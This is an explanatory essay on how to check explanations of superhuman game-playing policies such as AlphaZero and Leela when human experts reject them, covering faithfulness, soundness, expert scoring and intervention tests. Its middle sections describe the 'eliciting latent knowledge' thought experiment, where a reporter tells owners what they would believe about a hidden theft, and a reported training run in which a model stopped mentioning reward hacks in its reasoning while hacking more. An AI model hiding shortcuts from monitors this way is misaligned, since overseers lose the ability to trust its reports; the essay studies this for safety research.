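# Checking explanations of superhuman policies when human experts disagree with them

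## What an explanation of a superhuman move claims

In March 2016, in Seoul, DeepMind's computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles in the board game Go, by four games to one. The most famous moment of the match was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game, which AlphaGo won. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, as DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026). The AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, according to Google's account, published after the match.

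The 1-in-10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Most moves that no expert would play are bad. Google gave the same figure for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, the move that beat AlphaGo.

Hassabis explains AlphaGo's move 37 by pointing out that about a hundred moves later, the stone was just where AlphaGo needed it to win. This explanation may well be correct, but it relies on hindsight, and the game would look the same if AlphaGo had placed the stone for a more immediate purpose and its later usefulness had been luck.

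A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps each situation to an action. AlphaGo is one example. A policy is superhuman when its actions get better results than those of the best human experts, though it can still be wrong in particular situations. An explanation of an action states why the policy chose it. Sometimes qualified people reject the explanation or the action itself, which is called expert dissent. The experts may be wrong, since the policy is stronger than they are, but the explanation may also be wrong, since whoever wrote it does not necessarily have the policy's skill.

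### How a chess or Go program picks a move

AlphaGo combines a search with two neural networks, which are mathematical functions whose many internal numbers are set by training. Google DeepMind's own page, *AlphaGo*, describes a "policy network" that selects the next move and a "value network" that predicts the winner. The policy network matters mostly as a filter, because Go offers far too many moves to examine them all. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describes this network as the part that cuts down the number of moves to consider.

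AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, has one network with two outputs. One output gives a probability to each possible move and the other estimates how the game will end. Both feed a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats the same cycle many times:

1. Starting from the current position, the search follows a path of moves, favouring those to which the network gave a high probability and those that have turned out well so far.
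2. When the path reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates that position's value.
3. The search works this estimate into the running average of every move along the path.

The search visits good moves more often, and the program plays a move that the search has visited heavily. It can therefore play a move that looked unpromising to the policy network if the positions that follow prove better than expected. So the policy network is only one component of the program's policy, which in the general sense is the whole process of choosing a move from a position, including the search.

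The user of a chess program (an "engine") normally sees two products of this work. The first is an evaluation, a score for the position. AlphaZero's score is an expected result, which course slides from the University at Buffalo write as

e = Pr(win) + ½ Pr(draw).

Most other engines use centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. The slides relate the two scales by a logistic curve, e = 1/(1 + exp(−kv)), where v is the score in centipawns and k sets the steepness. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) uses a conversion from the chess site Lichess, under which an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns gives a winning chance of roughly 57 to 61%. These figures fit a k of about 0.0037.

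The same score can mean different things in different programs. According to the documentation of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, a score of +1.0 now means a 50% probability of winning, and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. On the logistic curve, a score of zero gives 50%, because the curve in effect counts a draw as half a win. According to the Buffalo slides, an engine may also change its scores in any way that keeps the moves in the same order. People who disagree about which of two moves is better can rely on that order and, roughly, on the size of the gap between the scores.

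The second output is the main line, the sequence of best moves the engine found for both sides.

Neither product is an explanation in the ordinary sense. Matthew Sadler, a chess grandmaster (the game's highest title) who co-wrote a book on AlphaZero's games, complained in The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022) that engines bring out the key points of a position "but never the actual key point itself". To find it, Sadler runs many engine games from the position under varied conditions and infers the reason himself from the results, for example that one side has to exchange queens.

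### A queen move that most players would pass over

A position from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a reason can contain. White, about to play move 37, has a queen and rooks aimed at a weakened black king on f8, on the kingside (files e to h). Most players would continue there with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first rank on the queenside (files a to d). This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to reorganise, but Schut and colleagues call it the only plan that maintains White's advantage.

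*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the longer preprint of the same work, includes part of AlphaZero's calculation. In the main line, Black answers 37.Qc1 by moving the king to g7. White brings one rook to e1 and the other to c2, puts the bishop on a4 and pushes a pawn to e5. On move 43 the bishop captures on c6 and Black's queen recaptures. The line stops a move later, after a white knight goes to b3, with the verdict that White is better. The preprint also describes the plan in words. White cannot break through on the kingside, so the queen heads for c4 and the other pieces regroup towards the queenside, with moves such as Re1, Ba4 and e5 to follow.

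A grandmaster who studied the position for a fixed time missed this idea and chose Rxh5, judging it the only way for White to equalise. The grandmaster therefore disagreed with AlphaZero about the evaluation of the position as well as the move, since AlphaZero's calculation gives White the better game.

AlphaZero produced the move and the line, but the researchers wrote the descriptions and warn that these may not capture the full depth of the ideas.

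### Four claims in one explanation

In short, the explanation is that White should play Qc1 rather than Rxh5 because the kingside attack achieves nothing, while the pieces can be useful on the queenside. That sentence contains at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The simplest claim is that Qc1 is better than Rxh5. We could test it by searching both moves for longer, preferably with a different program, or by having strong players play many games from each resulting position. The claim that Qc1 is "the only plan to maintain an advantage" is much stronger, because it compares Qc1 with every legal move, and a single equally good alternative would refute it. If two moves have nearly the same value, the choice between them can be arbitrary and may need no explanation. When Schut and colleagues contrasted AlphaZero's preferred lines with inferior ones,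 they required a difference of at least 0.20 in estimated value, or of 10% in visits, or both.

Whether a move is "better" also depends on the opponent. In another position from the preprint, a drawn queen ending, AlphaZero as Black pushed a pawn to g4 and forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also held the draw, at no risk, and left White chances to go wrong. All of these moves are equal against perfect play, but the grandmaster was probably right to call g4 the worst of them against a person. An engine evaluation is evidence about which move is better against perfect play, and only weak evidence about which is better against a person.

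The explanation also includes claims about consequences: the attack fails, the queen reaches c4, and the pieces regroup. The lines only partly match these claims as worded. In the main line Re1, Ba4 and e5 all appear, but the queen stays on c1, behind the rook on c2, through move 44. It goes to c4 only in a side line, after 37...Qe5, and two moves later it captures on c6. White's bishop captures on the same square in the main line. Pressure against c6 may therefore describe what Qc1 achieves better than the queen's route to c4 does, though three short variations are weak evidence for this. Better evidence would come from many continuations with good replies by Black, including continuations after Rxh5 for comparison. Press and Golubev make this comparison part of their definition of an explanation, which has to name something that becomes true after one move and not after the alternative.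 The failure of the attack is the hardest consequence to establish, because it covers every attacking try White has.

A reason should also hold beyond the case that prompted it. Schut and colleagues treat the Qc1 position as one example of a wider idea, which they describe as dynamic piece manoeuvres that span the board, though they warn about oversimplifying. If that is the reason for Qc1, the same kind of manoeuvre should work in other positions with the same features and fail where those features are missing. Press and Golubev give the example of "Black has a pawn on d6", which falls short of this standard. The statement correctly separated their sample positions that followed a strong move from those that followed a weaker one, but it explained almost nothing about why White stood better. It was still true in a nearby negative, a position that closely resembles the good ones but lacks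 the advantage.

Another AlphaZero position shows how close a nearby negative can be. White plays the bishop to g5, Black chases it with a pawn move to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, a square it could have reached in one move. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White is better in that line with the black pawn on h6, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved there. An explanation that cited White's active pieces but left out the pawn would fit the actual game and fail in a position that differs by one pawn move. Testing whether an explanation generalizes requires positions that were not used to form it, and near misses like this one are the most informative.

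The last claim, about mechanism, is that the stated reason caused the network to choose the move. Chess analysis cannot test this. Mathematically, AlphaZero chose its line because each move in it had the highest estimated value, and Schut and colleagues note that many conceptual explanations could fit that fact. A line may score highest because it increases something desirable, such as piece activity, or because it avoids something harmful. For Qc1, the reasons "it brings the pieces to the queenside" and "it avoids a capture on h5 that throws away the advantage" would lead to the same move with the same score.

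Evidence on mechanism has to come from inside the program, and finding a concept there is a start. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. But a network can represent a concept without using it to choose a move, as the 2023 preprint points out. Showing that the network uses the concept requires changing the representation and checking whether the move changes. The move may also depend on the search. If the network alone would have favoured Rxh5 and the search changed the choice to Qc1, the reason for Qc1 lies partly in the thousands of continuations the search examined and not in any single idea.

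### Faithful and sound

An explanation is faithful if its mechanism claim correctly describes what made the model choose the action. It is sound if its claims about the comparison, the consequences and the generality are true of the task itself, regardless of what the model computed.

Either property can hold without the other. The table shows four hypothetical cases for the explanation "Qc1, because the kingside attack fails."

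| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The attack does fail, and AlphaZero chose Qc1 for that reason. | The attack would have worked. AlphaZero misjudged it and chose Qc1 because of the misjudgement. |
| Unfaithful | The attack does fail, but AlphaZero chose Qc1 for some other reason. | The attack would have worked, and AlphaZero chose Qc1 for some other reason. |

A sound but unfaithful explanation is useful to a chess coach, because a pupil who learns it learns something true about chess, but it is a poor guide to what AlphaZero will do next. An engineer looking for the program's weaknesses needs a faithful explanation, and may learn most from one that reveals a mistake. Superhuman programs can still make mistakes, and AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol.

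Published explanations often aim for either soundness or faithfulness, but not both. Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well chess ideas separate good positions from bad ones, not whether those ideas reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. A high score would be evidence of soundness but would not show whether the explanation is faithful.

The distinction also helps in interpreting expert disagreement, because an expert may accept the move and reject only the reason. In the position with the bishop move to g5, the grandmaster who had preferred the direct route to e3 accepted AlphaZero's move after seeing its calculation, and called it clever. The grandmaster reasoned that the pawn on h6 spoils a later advance of Black's f-pawn and gives White's own pawns a target. Schut and colleagues stress a different benefit, that the pawn on h6 makes the queen sacrifice possible. Both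 explanations may be sound, and the chess doesn't show which, if either, is faithful. Experts also disagree with each other about reasons. Press and Golubev showed titled players two positions and asked which of two explanations better accounted for one position being superior. Two players who judged the same question picked the same explanation 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

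Researchers have three main ways to check an explanation against the task. They can test the comparison, and the consequences line by line, by consulting an oracle, which may be an exact one that supplies proved answers or a fallible one that searches deeply. They can test the consequences and the generality by comparing the explanation's predictions with results that weren't used to produce it. They can also run a teaching study, as Schut and colleagues did with four grandmasters, in which they give a student the explanation and measure the student's performance on new cases. This tests whether the explanation generalizes in a form that someone can use. The mechanism claim needs separate experiments on the model itself.

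## Why expert approval cannot settle the dispute

Asking experts whether an explanation is right would be simpler, and researchers often do this. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of check for explanations written by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Its benchmark covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. In one, a model predicts from a patient's records whether the patient is at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

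### Matching explanations to expert criteria

Each task has a list of criteria, each stating one piece of knowledge that specialists use. One of the sepsis criteria is that patients over 65 deteriorate faster and die more often. An AI research tool drafted the lists from the academic literature. Ten specialists then corrected them, leaving about 90% of the draft unchanged.

A language model does the scoring in four steps:

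1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other.
2. It discards claims that have no basis in the input or no bearing on the prediction.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and judges them as a group. The group gets 1 if it fully captures the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not.
4. It gives each claim the highest score among the groups that contain it, and averages over all the claims. Discarded claims count as 0.

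This method measures some useful things well. In an example from Havaldar and colleagues, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One cites the patient's age, which is 37, and visible distress. The other cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard checklist for inflammation. A doctor can check the second explanation against the chart and medical knowledge, and it gets the higher score. The method also penalises invented observations and doesn't reward padding. Because the criteria are set for the task rather than for particular examples, it can score new explanations without more input from the experts.

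A claim that matches none of the experts' criteria scores 0 whether it is true or false, so the method cannot reward a reason that the experts did not already have. Suppose that grandmasters had written criteria for attacking positions before they saw AlphaZero's games, and that one criterion was to bring more force against an exposed king. An explanation of Rxh5 based on that criterion could score 1. The explanation of Qc1 also cites the exposed king, but claims that the attack fails and that the pieces are more useful on the queenside. If only half of its claims match the criteria, it scores 0.5, which is lower than the score for Rxh5 even though Qc1 is the stronger move.

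Havaldar and colleagues let users substitute other experts' criteria, which helps when experts disagree with each other but not when they all miss the same thing.

The study also tested whether expert-like explanations usually come with correct answers. Across six models and four prompting methods, most of the correlations were weak or statistically insignificant, although the benchmark was large enough to detect moderate ones. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right, even on tasks that specialists understand well. Low scores are also ambiguous. Depending on the model and the prompt, the sepsis explanations averaged between 0.30 and 0.56, while the politeness explanations averaged between 0.64 and 0.90. The models may have reasoned worse about sepsis, or the sepsis list may leave out more of what matters.

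### Plausible, faithful and sound

Computer scientists usually call an explanation that convinces people "plausible". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones and argues that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility.

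Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used. They think this may be the worst case, worse than an explanation nobody believes.

They also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps users. In their thought experiment, a program is supposed to highlight the words that drove a model's answer. Instead, it highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though every explanation would be false.

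This argument is about faithfulness. Expert review could still be defended as a test of soundness, but experts can judge soundness only as well as they know the task. For most AI systems, they know enough. For example, any reader can tell whether a reviewer calling the plot tedious is a good reason to classify a film review as negative. But a superhuman policy is most useful in situations where experts don't know enough to judge its reasons.

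Experts can still recognise many things they could not have found. The grandmaster who had preferred the direct bishop move to e3 accepted AlphaZero's detour through g5 after seeing the calculation. An expert's opinion after studying the evidence therefore deserves more weight than a first reaction, but it can still be wrong. If the calculation had been too long or too strange to follow, the grandmaster could have kept rejecting a sound explanation.

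Researchers have not found a direct measurement of faithfulness to replace human ratings. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they rely on indirect tests that are based on different assumptions and can give different results.

### Training on approval

The problem is worse when developers train a system to produce explanations that people approve of than when experts only grade finished explanations. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the AI safety nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment to explain why.

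An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor is a model that forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions may be too complicated for anyone to follow, and the video may look good because someone has tampered with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast such a video correctly. To get this information, the owners add a "reporter", a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

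The owners can only train the reporter on questions whose answers they know, so they collect simple cases in which people can see what happened and reward the reporter for giving the same answers as people. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still in the vault.

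| What happens | What the video shows | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is stolen | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a faked video | The diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Training uses cases like the first two rows, where both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. The owners care about the third row, but their own answer to it is wrong. Adding such cases to the training data would make things worse, because the direct translator would lose reward for answering truthfully. If people mislabel 20 cases out of 1,000, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 980.

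A language model trained on grandmasters' ratings to explain AlphaZero's moves could learn to describe what AlphaZero computed, or to write what a grandmaster would find convincing. The ratings favour the second whenever the grandmasters are wrong, and can't distinguish between the two otherwise. Even if the model learned to describe the computation accurately, its explanations could be unsound, because they would repeat AlphaZero's mistakes.

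The argument shows that training on approval can fail, but not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already understands the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they admit it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

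The obvious repairs have problems too. More cameras or more attentive judges would catch more tampering, but a capable enough system could find plans that fool them as well. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers and choosing more or less at random among the stories a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary with the predictor's state without conveying any of the information in it.

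### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Google has since published a real case in which pressure on a model's explanations made them less faithful. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as "reward hacking", in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good grade without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

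Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks were about four times as common by the end of training.

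In a comparable run where the reasoning was not exposed to the penalty, hacking talk stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not produce a production model. The penalty also targeted something bad, whereas experts who reject a superhuman explanation may be penalising something good. Still, the model stopped talking about what the graders disliked but kept doing it, which is what Christiano and colleagues would worry about. Expert ratings are safer as a measurement after training than as a training target, because a model that has never trained on the ratings has had less opportunity to adapt to them.

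### How much a rejection should count

An expert's rejection of an explanation is still evidence. Experts often have information that the system lacks, as when doctors saw why a model had wrongly learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients. How much weight a rejection deserves depends on how often experts reject sound explanations compared with unsound ones.

Take an invented example. Before hearing from the experts, we think an explanation has a 60% chance of being sound. We also know that the experts reject 70% of unsound explanations. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the explanation is sound after they reject it:

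P(sound | rejected) = (0.6 × r) / (0.6 × r + 0.4 × 0.7),

where r is the share of sound explanations that the experts reject. If r is 10%, the result is 0.06 / 0.34, or about 18%, and we should probably drop the explanation. If r is 50%, the result is 0.30 / 0.58, or about 52%, and the rejection has told us very little. The next table adds two more values of r, and the chance that the explanation is sound if the experts approve of it instead.

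| Share of sound explanations rejected (r) | Chance of soundness after rejection | Chance of soundness after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 82% |
| 30% | 39% | 78% |
| 50% | 52% | 71% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |

If experts reject 70% of sound explanations, the same share as of unsound ones, their opinion is no evidence of whether an explanation is sound. If they reject more than 70% of sound explanations, a rejection would count in an explanation's favour. This could happen if the unsound explanations were written to please experts and the sound ones were full of unfamiliar ideas.

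To measure r, the share of sound explanations that experts reject, we need explanations whose soundness somebody has established without relying on expert opinion. We can't infer r from the experts' titles or confidence. The sample also has to resemble the disputed case. Experts might reject 10% of sound explanations for ordinary engine moves but half of those for moves like AlphaGo's move 37, and the average over both would understate the rejection rate for the second kind.

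A small sample gives only a rough estimate of r. If experts rejected 4 out of 40 sound explanations, the best estimate of r would be 10%, but a standard 95% interval would run from about 4% to 23%. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the chance of soundness after a rejection could be from about 8% to 33%.

Asking more experts adds little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three experts each reject 50% of sound explanations and 70% of unsound ones. If their errors are independent, three rejections lower the probability that an explanation is sound from 60% to about 35%. If they all learned the subject from the same books and always make the same mistakes, the second and third rejections add nothing, and the probability stays at 52%, where the first rejection left it. The rate of agreement between experts, such as the 63% among the titled chess players who compared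 explanations, doesn't measure r either, since experts can agree and be wrong.

An expert's objection is also more useful when it comes with a reason. The grandmaster who criticised AlphaZero's pawn push to g4 said that other moves also held the draw and gave White chances to go wrong. Anyone with a chess engine can check whether those moves hold the draw, and if they do, that point stands regardless of how often grandmasters are mistaken.

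### Track records

Philosophers have studied a closely related problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each
- assessments of the two by third parties, including formal credentials
- the interests and biases of each
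- the past track record of each

The first four are weak guides when one of the "experts" is a superhuman policy or a program that explains it. Goldman thinks that a layperson can learn something from watching a debate, for example if one side answers every objection and the other can't, but warns that polished speakers can seem better informed than they are, and language models are very polished speakers. The number of experts on each side counts for less if they all take their views from one source, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman also notes that credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. As for interests, a grandmaster may be reluctant to admit that a program understands chess better, and the company that built the program has a stake in showing that it does.

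The remaining option is an expert's track record, which a layperson can use only if outsiders can check some of the expert's statements. Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if the layperson can't establish whether it is true, and "exoteric" if it lies outside the expert's specialty and the layperson may be able to check it, perhaps only later. "The kingside attack fails" is esoteric for most people, but they can easily check "White will win this game" once the game is over.

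When judging an explanation of a superhuman policy, it matters whose track record we rely on and what task it covers. AlphaZero's results come from choosing moves, so they are good evidence that Qc1 is better than Rxh5. They are much weaker evidence that an explanation of Qc1 is sound, because people wrote the explanation. The explainer, human or machine, needs its own record of earlier explanations that later proved true or false. Similarly, a grandmaster's tournament results are a record of playing chess, and only indirect evidence of skill at telling sound explanations from unsound ones.

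Goldman distinguishes the problem laypeople face in judging experts from the one experts face in judging each other. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman cites, observes that scientists often rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's views with their own. This works well between equals. But an expert who rates a superhuman policy this way will mark it down whenever the policy is right and the expert is wrong. On the disputed questions, the expert is therefore in the layperson's position and needs evidence that doesn't depend on the expert's own opinion.

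### When the experts' answers were wrong

Physicists recently faced this problem with their own answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, all supplied by specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Each answer is hard to guess and usually a number, so the researchers could grade AI systems automatically.

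The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first appeared to get several problems wrong. Chandra and colleagues reviewed these problems with the specialists and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases. Astra scored 49 out of 50, missing only an unusual problem that none of the five systems solved. Nearly all the disagreements between Astra and the answer key were therefore due to errors in the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found faulty evaluations when physicists regraded existing benchmarks.

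Physicists may often be right to reject a system's solution. A weaker system, GLM 5.3, solved only 21 of the 50 problems, and some of its errors would have been obvious to an expert. For one problem in four-dimensional spacetime, it used formulas that hold only in five dimensions.

The difference depends partly on how likely the system was to be right before grading. If graders reject 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, the invented rates used earlier, then a rejected answer from a system that is right 98% of the time still has about an 88% chance of being right. For a system that is right 42% of the time, the chance is about 9%. We should therefore recheck the answer key when graders reject the first system's answer, but discard the second system's answer.

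*TheoPhysEval* tested answers, not explanations, and its disputes were unusually easy to settle because the specialists could redo the calculation and find their own mistake. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions needed correcting, so their results don't show how often experts reject right answers. They also describe rechecking answers only when Astra's differed from the specialist's. If both had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been marked correct. That could have happened, since some specialists used AI tools to help solve their problems.

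## Testing whether the explanation describes the model

Even if White's kingside attack fails in the Qc1 position, that may not have influenced AlphaZero's choice. To find out, researchers have to change something in the model or its input and see whether the move changes.

### How an intervention works

An intervention test has four steps:

1. State which input or internal feature the explanation credits, precisely enough for someone else to find it. For Qc1, "the attack fails" might become a pattern of activity in one layer of the network that differs between positions where such attacks fail and positions where they work.
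2. Predict how the choice should change without that feature. If the explanation is faithful, weakening the pattern should shift probability from Qc1 towards Rxh5.
3. Change that feature and nothing else, and run the network again.
4. Make a control change of similar size to something the explanation doesn't mention, and compare the two effects.

The control matters because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a network will change its moves. If the targeted change has the predicted effect and the control doesn't, the network probably used the feature. If neither has an effect, the network may not use the feature, or it may carry the same information elsewhere.

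Changing the input is easier than changing the network's internal activity, but with a strong policy the result is harder to interpret. If we moved a black piece so that the kingside attack worked, any good program should switch to Rxh5, whatever its original reason for playing Qc1. The most informative input changes therefore leave the best action unchanged. Changes inside the network avoid this problem because the board position stays the same.

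### Saliency maps that failed the test

Many explanations of game-playing programs rely on saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed papers that used these maps to explain programs playing Atari video games. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty went beyond identifying the influential parts of the image and proposed an explanation of the program's behaviour, but only three of the 46 had any further experimental support.

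Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. The first concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Programs often open a tunnel through the wall, and a popular explanation is that they learn to aim at it. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel. If the program had learned to recognise tunnels, this bright region should have moved with the tunnel. But it became fainter when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The map is therefore poor evidence for the tunnel explanation. The explanation could still be true, because the researchers measured changes in the map, not where the program sent the ball.

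The second test did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced performance by different amounts, but the score's saliency hardly changed. The agent did, surprisingly, depend on the score, as the saliency map indicated, but the map didn't show which changes would do the most harm. The third test checked an impression people had from watching the game, that enemies were more salient when they were near the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or further away made almost no difference.

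Atrey and colleagues also warn about badly designed interventions. Many saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which creates images that the game could never produce, and a network's response to such images may mean little. They call an intervention "fat-hand" if it changes more than the experimenter intended. For example, moving the player to test the effect of an enemy's distance also changes which paths are open.

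Saliency maps can still suggest what to test. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained Breakout programs with four learning algorithms and added up the saliency of each kind of object. The bricks accounted for about 60% of the total saliency in programs trained with DQN and QR-DQN, but only about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO. The researchers then recoloured the bricks, which doesn't change how the game should be played. The DQN and QR-DQN programs lost almost all their reward, while the others were barely affected. The researchers also recoloured a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall as a control, and this had no measurable effect on any of the programs.

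QR-DQN normally scored about as well as A2C and PPO, so those scores alone didn't reveal this weakness. The experiment shows that some programs depended on the colour of the bricks, but it doesn't show what they used the bricks for.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program built on the same principles as AlphaZero. Its policy network is strong even without search, with a rating above 2600 on Lichess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this network works out future moves internally or relies only on patterns in the current position.

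In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though the knight never goes there. Leela is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the information stored at h4 alone.

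Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made one small change to a copy of the board, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version's, so that simple pattern recognition would be unlikely to explain the difference. They then used a technique called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original board while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board.

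They measured the effect in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the correct move. Patching the square of White's second move, h4 in the example, reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding control, they also patched 61 other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the destination of the first move, and kept only the largest effect. The average reduction was 0.55, which would cut 50% only to about 37%.

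They also found a route the information takes. Attention heads are components that copy information between squares, and one head in layer 12 often copies it from the square of White's second move to the square of the first. Cutting this link reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

A third experiment used a probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's activations. The probe predicted White's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights. Because a probe shows only that the activations contain the information, the patching results are better evidence that Leela used it.

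Jenner and colleagues' evidence comes from difficult tactical puzzles that Leela solved, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found weaker signs of look-ahead as far as White's fourth move. When Leela was split between two good first moves, disrupting the follow-up to one often made it favour the other, as we would expect if it was comparing the two lines. But the mechanism varied with the position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when Black captured on the square White had just moved to, and much less in other cases. An explanation that faithfully describes how the network chose one move may therefore not describe how it chose another.

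Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans or has learned very sophisticated patterns. The experiments support the claim that Leela used information about the rook's arrival on h4, but not the claim that it first considered the knight move, then saw that the pawn had to capture, and finally noticed the checkmate.

### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

A mechanism can also be active without determining the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off the contributions of later layers to find the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead still worked and raised the probability of the correct move, but not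 enough for the network to choose it.

In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that a learned preference for safety in the late layers had overridden the solution. To test this, they found a direction in the network's activations that made it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. As a control, they pushed along 50 random directions, with the size of the push tuned in the same way, and this helped much less.

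This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but it may not be the whole cause. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push led Leela to solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It may simply make Leela more aggressive, which helps because puzzles often reward aggression. The push also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, though Leela solved 519 new ones.

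These explanations apply to the network alone. With enough search, the complete program solves the forgotten puzzles, so an accurate explanation of the network's first choice could be wrong for the move the program finally plays.

### Extracting a concept that has no name

These experiments on Leela started from ideas people already had, such as future moves and safety. But the reason for a move like Qc1 may be an idea that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues looked for such ideas by comparing the line AlphaZero chose with lines its search rejected.

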